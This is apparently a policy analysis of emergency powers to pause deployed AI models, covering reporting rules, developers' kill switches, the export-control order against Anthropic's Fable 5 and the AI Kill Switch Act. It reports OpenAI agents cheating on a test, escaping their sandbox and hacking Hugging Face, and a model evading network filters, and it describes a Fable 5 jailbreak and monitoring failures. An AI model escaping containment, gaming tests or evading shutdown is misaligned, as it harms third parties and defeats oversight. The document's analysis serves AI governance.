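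| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, other periods for other harms | Published July 2025, voluntary |

Although the EU Code is voluntary, it has some force because developers of the most capable models have binding duties under the AI Act and can sign the Code to show that they meet them. A company that doesn't sign has to show this by other means. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

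These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but an AI agent can do a lot in that time. Suppose a deployed agent breaks into a company's servers at noon on Monday, and the developer learns of it at once. If the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have until noon on Saturday to report it to EU regulators. New York's law, once it takes effect, would require a report by Thursday. California's 24-hour rule would apply only if somebody's life or health were in immediate danger. A report can help officials warn other possible victims, but the reporting deadline does not itself require the developer to stop the agent.

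China requires more before release and gives more detailed guidance for afterwards. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment. National guidelines issued in September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and describe four stages for providers to follow, from preparation to recovery. A technical standard from April 2025 also advises providers to set up mechanisms for rapid response. Both documents are recommendations, however, and Zhang and colleagues observe that the Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic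 risks and to commit in advance to safeguards at set capability thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues' proposal is mostly about prevention. They say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Pausing a deployed model is an emergency measure, like a fire escape, and none of these reporting rules guarantees that a developer can do it.

### Four premises

Those who would rely on developers' controls, and do without a new shutdown power, need something like the following argument:

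1. The developer holds the switches.
2. The developer sees trouble first.
3. Controls in daily use are more likely to work in an emergency than controls built only for one.
4. The developer will use them when it should.

If all four are true, the law can concentrate on plans and reports. Much of the recent evidence comes from two incidents at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents trying to cheat on an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 20, another model got around the internet restrictions on its training environment. Neither case involved a public product. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the July models lacked the safeguards the company uses for its customers, and the main one was an internal prototype it never intended to release.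 The incidents are therefore better evidence of how a developer behaves under pressure than of how well its public controls work.

### The developer holds the switches

For a hosted model this is largely true, as the June order against Fable 5 showed. The exception is a cloud service such as Amazon's, where the host controls the shutdown. But the host, like the developer, operates its controls every day, so a law could place the same duties on both.

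Copies outside the company are a more serious problem. A developer cannot switch off weights that somebody has downloaded or stolen. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and that standard defences such as firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. The developer could then stop the model on its own servers while other copies kept running.

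Model theft is a real concern, but it is a weak reason to prefer a new shutdown power, because an official's order to the developer would reach only the servers the developer could already stop itself. Preventing theft would help more, as would knowing who has enough computing power to run a stolen model. Somani and colleagues recommend stronger protection for model weights and government tracking of computing resources.

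### The developer sees trouble first

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's staff spotted one escape and cleaned up the compromised system, but missed another two days later. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and investigate the attack. In another case, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September.

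Victims have the advantage of seeing the damage, but they often cannot see what caused it. When Hugging Face first described the attack, it could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, so it could not have told a regulator what to switch off. OpenAI could have, because it had the records it later used to reconstruct what the agents had done.

That premise is too strong, because an outsider may notice the harm first, although the developer is usually best placed to trace it to a model. An emergency plan therefore has to get outside reports to the developer quickly, and this can fail for mundane reasons. Scott describes a researcher who got Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to produce explicit content, which the company's rules forbid, reported it through the official channel and received only automated replies. Explicit content would hardly justify taking a model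 offline, but a report of something worse might have received the same response.

Developers' methods for detecting danger are also less mature than the premise implies. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Developers rely on tests before release and on their own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A government with a new emergency power would face the same difficulty, usually with less data. These weaknesses are therefore a better reason to add outside testers and protected channels for employees, which Somani and colleagues also recommend, than to give an official the whole decision.

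### Controls in daily use are more likely to work

The best argument for adapting developers' existing controls is probably that they get regular use. Staff who suspend accounts every day know how to do it and will usually have found the bugs, whereas a special emergency switch that nobody has used since it was installed could fail the first time. But a company that suspends individual accounts every day may almost never stop a whole model, so its control for doing that may be just as untested as a switch designed by the government.

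On September 20 the broad control failed. The model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

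OpenAI said that the run's failure to stop also caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff who expect an automatic control to stop a run in an emergency may assume there is no emergency if the run continues. The control therefore needs a way to report that it has failed, and the person on duty needs permission to act without it.

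OpenAI's response was a system called Control Room, announced in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system signals Control Room to end the job, then within 35 seconds these checks fail and the model produces nothing more for it. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the system doesn't have to handle every check afresh. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail.

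The design answers the objection well because it makes the emergency control part of daily operations. Ordinary jobs pass through the same check that would stop a dangerous one, so engineers should discover quickly if the check is not running. The control also doesn't depend on each researcher's code responding to a stop command. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the code can continue running but gets no further output from the model.

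Control Room shortens only the last step. The 35 seconds begin when it receives an instruction, and on September 20 up to 18 minutes had already passed before a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has not published how often the system has ended a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Control Room also covers research, not the public service, where OpenAI says it already has other ways to take models down. A failure that blocked every request would delay researchers by an afternoon, but in the public service it might leave a hospital without its prescription checks, so copying the design there would be a harder choice.

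### The developer will use them when it should

The first three premises are about ability, and they hold with some changes. It is harder to fix the premise that developers are willing to act. A developer that takes its best model offline loses income immediately, angers customers and may send them to a competitor. If it waits and nothing happens, hardly anyone will know that it took a risk.

The events of July fit this worry. After the first escape, OpenAI had a warning and the means to stop, but it shut the models down only after they had hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Bonta called the Hugging Face case one of 80 incidents that showed a loss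 of control. These are accusations in a lawsuit, and the July facts also fit a simpler explanation, that the staff thought they had fixed the problem.

Companies have also been withdrawing safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's conclusion that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. Those pledges concerned development, so they are only indirect evidence about deployed models. But a company that no longer wants to promise a unilateral pause in development is unlikely to be more willing to pause a deployed model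 unilaterally.

Developers have also shown restraint in several cases. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also set a 30-minute limit for alerts and told teams to pause work if they could not quickly rule out a false alarm. After September 20 it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and abandoned the run that had escaped. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that stopping put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, although it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

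These pauses were costly and shouldn't be dismissed as publicity. But they are a poor test of the premise, because they delayed future products while customers apparently kept the ones they were already paying for. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in 2025 did affect a public product, but the company had the previous version ready and lost little by going back to it. No developer seems yet to have voluntarily withdrawn its most profitable model, with no good substitute, because of a danger the public hadn't noticed. A sensible guess is that developers will act when they would lose little by it or when the harm is already visible, and will hesitate otherwise.

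More openness could reduce that hesitation. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its safety work. One of them, Apollo Research, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions for selected models, so it could notice if the company repeatedly ignored warnings. That would embarrass OpenAI, which gives the company some reason to act, but an outside assessor cannot turn off a dangerous model itself.

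Competition is the other part of the problem. OpenAI's leaders argue for common standards so that a company that takes more precautions does not fall behind its rivals. Companies have trouble agreeing on such standards among themselves. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A law could remove much of the disadvantage of stopping first by imposing the same duty on everyone. The developer would still decide whether the duty applied in a given case. If it decided wrongly, somebody outside the company would have to overrule it within hours, but California's lawsuit came about four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

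## Using existing law: the 2026 export-control order against Anthropic and other powers

When a developer leaves a dangerous model running, officials may be able to stop it under existing law. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export-control law, which limits what companies may send abroad, to cut off every user's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It acted about a day after hearing of a problem. But the law was meant to control foreigners' access to American technology, and the danger was that anyone, including Americans, might use the models to break into computers.

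### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday night Amazon, an Anthropic investor and one of its cloud hosts, called officials to share a report in which its researchers got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

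Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, the Anthropic source told Axios, explaining only that there was a national security threat. The deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. (Some later summaries attach the 90 minutes to the letter. In Axios' account they belong to the phone call.)

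That Friday shows the value of a legal power. Persuasion and a deadline given by telephone had both failed, but the letter worked in under five hours. Lutnick had backed it with a threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. Exporters normally check the published rules to see whether they need a licence. The bureau can also send a company a private "is informed" letter that requires a licence for particular transactions, without consulting the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that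 Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. Those letters concerned specific buyers, and a public rule often followed.

Lutnick used the same method on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company could apply for a licence, so the order wasn't formally a ban, but under one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, officials review applications with a presumption of denial, according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

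That provision lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use this ground for a requirement that covered every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

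Lutnick's other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section expressly allows the government to impose interim controls by informing a person that they need a licence, which suits an emergency. However, it limits these controls to technologies identified through an interagency process that must include a public comment period (GovInfo). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Kessler was contrasting such letters with licence applications, so his answer leaves open whether AI models had ever gone through the process that the statute describes.

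### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, and checking location would not have helped much. The export rules count a German student on a visa in Boston as a foreign person, but not an American on holiday in Berlin. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, so checking passports would not have been enough either. Anthropic would have needed to know many users' immigration status to classify them correctly.

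Many requests also arrive through other companies' software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. Suppose an insurer in Ohio has built Fable 5 into its claims software. Anthropic sees one corporate account, but 300 employees use it, four of them foreign nationals, and the software may not record which employee's work prompted each request. With criminal penalties at stake, Anthropic could reliably exclude those four only by excluding all 300.

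Commerce's advice had given companies little reason to prepare for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company in an opinion that cloud computing providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. The opinion concerned rented computing power rather than AI models, but Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied widely on it and on two later opinions.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

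David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration imposed export controls reluctantly, and only after that refusal. He argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon.

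The news outlet Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. She said defenders need AI models to find flaws in this way.

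Some observers suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute about military uses of its models, and the two were in court. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. The order was a private letter to a single company, with no published reasons, which did little to dispel the suspicion.

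Much of the technical disagreement was about what counts as breaking a safeguard. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had only got into the margin. But an official who sees a request succeed when it should have been blocked can't tell from that how far the same method might go. The model was also more capable than its rivals. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

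The later tests mostly support Anthropic. In its account of the following weeks, Anthropic reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, a fact missing from its first statement. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

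Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but anyone who has the Amazon report can easily check it by giving the same prompts to GPT-5.5. Amazon and the government also took part in reviewing the evidence. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This account is awkward for Kessler, who told Congress that the order had rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, and who named the same centre when asked who does such evaluations.

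None of this means it was foolish to worry on Thursday night. But the government had most of a day before Lutnick's letter went out, and trying the same prompts on a weaker model would probably have taken an hour or two.

Anthropic could also have done more that day by sending cybersecurity questions to an older model, as it already did with biology questions, while the two sides examined the report. This would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else would have kept Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The claim is self-serving but quite believable.

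### The terms of return

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick lifted its licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, while Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if safety depends on who is using the model, because officials can vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

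The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The first letter had been based entirely on nationality. Two weeks later, foreigners could use the more dangerous of the two models if they worked for one of these employers, a condition Anthropic could actually check.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the rate of these additional false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the classifier's benefit justified them. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities according to Anthropic's tests. The classifier therefore did very little to remedy what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, though it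 may still be worth having in case someone could have extended the technique to things that only Fable 5 can do.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. He wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The word "approve" is striking because the president had signed an executive order on AI security on June 2 that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

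According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's final letter records Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.) Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

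Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define either condition. Anthropic had its models back, but neither it nor its competitors knew what kind of jailbreak would prompt another letter.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the server. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that when a foreign customer uses software on an American server without downloading it, nobody has exported the software. The bureau added that technology might still be exported, so the opinion doesn't rule out Lutnick's position.

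For foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the idea of a deemed export, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. The argument therefore works only if using a model counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model doesn't qualify. In 2016 the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone typing questions to Fable 5 sees neither the source code that programmers write nor the object code that a computer executes. The rules on deemed exports exclude even object code, although an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

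Commerce can reasonably point to distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, access starts to resemble a transfer. But according to the Harvard essay, the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code a release, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access one. Distillation also takes a massive number of questions, which makes it a good argument for capping how many any one customer can send, but not for cutting off a Norwegian student who asks ten a day.

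Another theory is that the models' individual answers are the exports. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, pointed out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, a definition that could cover instructions for a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the two models themselves and did not mention any particular kind of output.

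The statute also bars Commerce from using the section that Lutnick cited to control anything protected by a list of exceptions in sanctions law, and that list includes "informational materials". The Harvard essay describes this exception as missing from the export regulations. But the section incorporates it by reference, so the argument that a chatbot's answers are informational materials may be stronger than the essay suggests.

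No court has decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Another challenger would start at a disadvantage because Congress has exempted export controls from the ordinary statutory rules on rulemaking and judicial review, as Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows.

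Both Congress and Commerce have acted as though the law were unclear. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would hardly be necessary if they already applied. The bill had still not become law in November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but that month Commerce issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The same rule deleted the entry for the weights of highly advanced models from the export-control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce had not been enforcing that entry, but Rozenshtein had called weights the cleanest fit for export law, and the deletion came five months after the department treated a conversation with a model as an export.

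### Powers held by other officials

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that fits the problem much better. The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request safeguards when its own evaluation has produced a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

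Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could not use this power until August 2, 2026, seven weeks after Lutnick's letter. The process may also be slow, because the Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and a provider normally has at least ten working days to give its views before a measure takes effect. The Commission can skip that hearing in urgent cases, but it would still need evidence it was willing to defend. Its authority also covers only the EU market. A developer could comply fully while customers elsewhere kept using the model, and an agent rented by a customer in Texas could still attack a hospital in Lyon.

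Data-protection authorities can act much faster. On January 28, 2025, Italy's authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered it to limit its processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect, which in practice meant blocking the service there. The authority issued a similar order against OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Blocking a whole country is crude, but a company can do it without checking users' citizenship.

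A data-protection authority can act only on a data-protection problem. A model could give users accurate advice on poisoning a reservoir and still handle their personal data lawfully. The order also could not stop people from running DeepSeek's openly released models on their own computers.

Product law offers a more useful design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing a medical device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it, if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. The company can then have an informal hearing within ten days, after which the FDA can cancel the order or expand it into a recall. This lets officials act first but requires them to defend the decision soon afterward. The power covers software that counts as a medical device, but general-purpose chatbots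 usually do not qualify.

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | US Commerce Department | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Immediate; Fable 5 was off in under five hours | Foreign nationals everywhere, and in June everyone else too |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A breach of the provider's duties, or a serious systemic risk | Normally at least ten working days, less if urgent | The EU market |
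| Limit on data processing | National data-protection authority | Unlawful handling of personal data | Immediate; two days after the first inquiry to DeepSeek | Users in that country |
| Medical-device order | US FDA | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm | Immediate, with a hearing within ten days | Medical devices in the United States |

### Does existing law suffice?

The June order is the best evidence that existing law can be used for an emergency pause. Officials who believed they faced an emergency found a legal power, used it the same day and got a complete stop.

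But if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by cutting off only foreign nationals, and Americans, including criminals, would have kept the jailbroken model. If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks believed, the order gave adequate protection only because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, notes that during the suspension Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. Anthropic, or any other company that can check nationality, may therefore be able to comply with a similar order while leaving Americans' access in place.

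Export law is an even worse fit when the danger comes from the model itself. A licence requirement for foreign users would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no customer was using them.

The government's best reply is that it used the power it had against a danger that partly involved foreigners. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out much of this argument. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. If officials conclude that a jailbreak could give foreign users cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions afterwards. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of the legal theory, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. Officials also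 asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before ordering it to. An unnecessary stop would leave users without their best model for a few weeks, with older ones still available, whereas attack tools that reached a hostile intelligence service could not be taken back.

This is a fairly persuasive defence of what Lutnick did that Friday, although it would be more persuasive if someone had first tried the prompts on GPT-5.5. It is a weak argument that Congress can leave the law unchanged, because it rests on officials having had nothing better to use. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", but the tool worked in June because Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated despite disagreeing with it. A company with less to lose from a fight with the government might sue immediately, and a judge who doubted that using a model is an export could suspend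 the order during the emergency.

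## The case for new emergency powers written for AI

A legislature can settle much of that legal doubt by creating a power for this purpose. On July 23, 2026, six weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI model. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June, and say their bill addresses both that case and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill's text probably covers the attack, though that takes some argument, but it barely covers the jailbreak in the June case.

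### What the Act requires

The text on the U.S. House of Representatives website sets two size thresholds. An AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company counts as a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

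A new model has no revenue from the year before, so if the revenue test applies model by model, the Act could not have covered Anthropic on account of Fable 5 until 2027. The drafters presumably meant a company's income from all its large models. The Secretary could clarify this by rule, since the Act requires both definitions to be updated within 90 days and every year after that. A gap here would matter because new models are the ones most likely to surprise people.

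A covered company would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky. To suspend a use pattern, companies would have to build a way to block some uses of a model without stopping it entirely. They would also have 15 days to report an incident, the same as California's ordinary deadline. California's own advisers want to cut the state's deadline to 48 hours.

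The graduated measures are weaker than the sponsors' summary implies. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a model, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, but does not have to impose any of these requirements.

Everything else depends on the definition of a "covered incident". The Act recognises four kinds, provided they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

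- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights

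If the Secretary determines that such an incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order action proportionate to it. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the government would verify this by audit. The company can appeal but must obey the order in the meantime.

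Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At that maximum for defying an order, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's income from its model in 25 days, while the largest developers could afford to defy an order for much longer.

The Act also excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI on September 20 was also a technical defect. If a switch failed like that when the Secretary had ordered a public model shut off, the company might owe nothing as long as it repaired the switch within 30 days.

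### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal test ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The other model was the unreleased prototype. The Act's focus on public products and its exclusion of tests both seem to make it hard to apply.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the Act as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would leave out the unreleased model. The Act's wording is slightly broader. It defines a covered company partly by whether it offers a system to others, but it defines a covered system only by computing cost. OpenAI sells access to large models, so it would be a covered company, leaving aside the revenue problem. It would then have to be able to stop "a covered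 technology of such covered entity", which doesn't require that the particular system be on sale, so a prototype with a high enough computing cost would probably count.

The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. The Act defines red-teaming as a kind of structured testing done in a controlled environment, which doesn't describe an agent loose in another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the Act leaves undefined. Since the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, "other" testing may well include testing outside one. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the evaluation was still running while its agents were inside Hugging Face. A court might reject this argument, but waiting for a ruling would be risky while the agents were still active.

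The agents' goal is also open to dispute. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI described an evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that, by most accounts, this was a system "that was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had set the goal, and only the method was unintended. The Act's examples support the opposing view, because breaking out of a sandbox looks a lot like changing a safety restriction without authorisation.

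So the Act is better read as covering the attack, but the Secretary would need to win three arguments first. An order would also have come late, because OpenAI had already stopped the agents by the time it disclosed its part in the attack.

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. This suggests the bill was not a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, as the same *Reason* article says it may have been. The bill fits the attack badly because its drafters were probably thinking of something else, at a time when it seemed natural to assume that a test's effects would stay inside the test environment. An amendment that excludes tests only while their effects stay inside that environment would fix most of this.

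### A jailbreak that has hurt nobody

Fable 5 is the harder case for the sponsors. When Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards in June, nobody had died or lost $100 million. The model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor. It would be a stretch to argue that a model writing attack code for a stranger is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, because the goal is the stranger's. The exclusion for structured testing might also apply, since the researchers were testing the model.

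The Secretary could have identified the jailbreak as a risky use pattern, and Anthropic would have needed the technical ability to suspend it. But that clause requires companies only to have the ability. To make Anthropic use it, the Secretary would have had to issue an order, which is possible only after an incident has occurred.

Even the bill's supporters seem to have missed this. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill in the sponsors' press release for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The Act uses the words "credible risk" in the passage about the graduated measures that companies may have to be able to take, but not in the passage about orders. A company might therefore have to be ready to throttle its model on evidence of a credible risk, while the Secretary had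 no power to make it do so.

The Act applies much earlier when a model misbehaves than when a person misuses one. A model caught hiding a capability from a monitor has caused a covered incident, even if no harm followed. But suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that gets workable instructions for a dangerous pathogen out of a popular model, and the developer refuses to act. The Secretary could not order even a throttle until the instructions had contributed to ten deaths or enormous damage. That delay is hard to defend, because stopping the model afterwards would do almost no good.

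The Act would have stopped officials from acting in June even if their evidence had been excellent, though stopping them was arguably right because the evidence was thin. In practice, it might not have stopped them at all, because nothing in the bill repeals or limits the export-control power. Officials who could not find a covered incident could send another letter.

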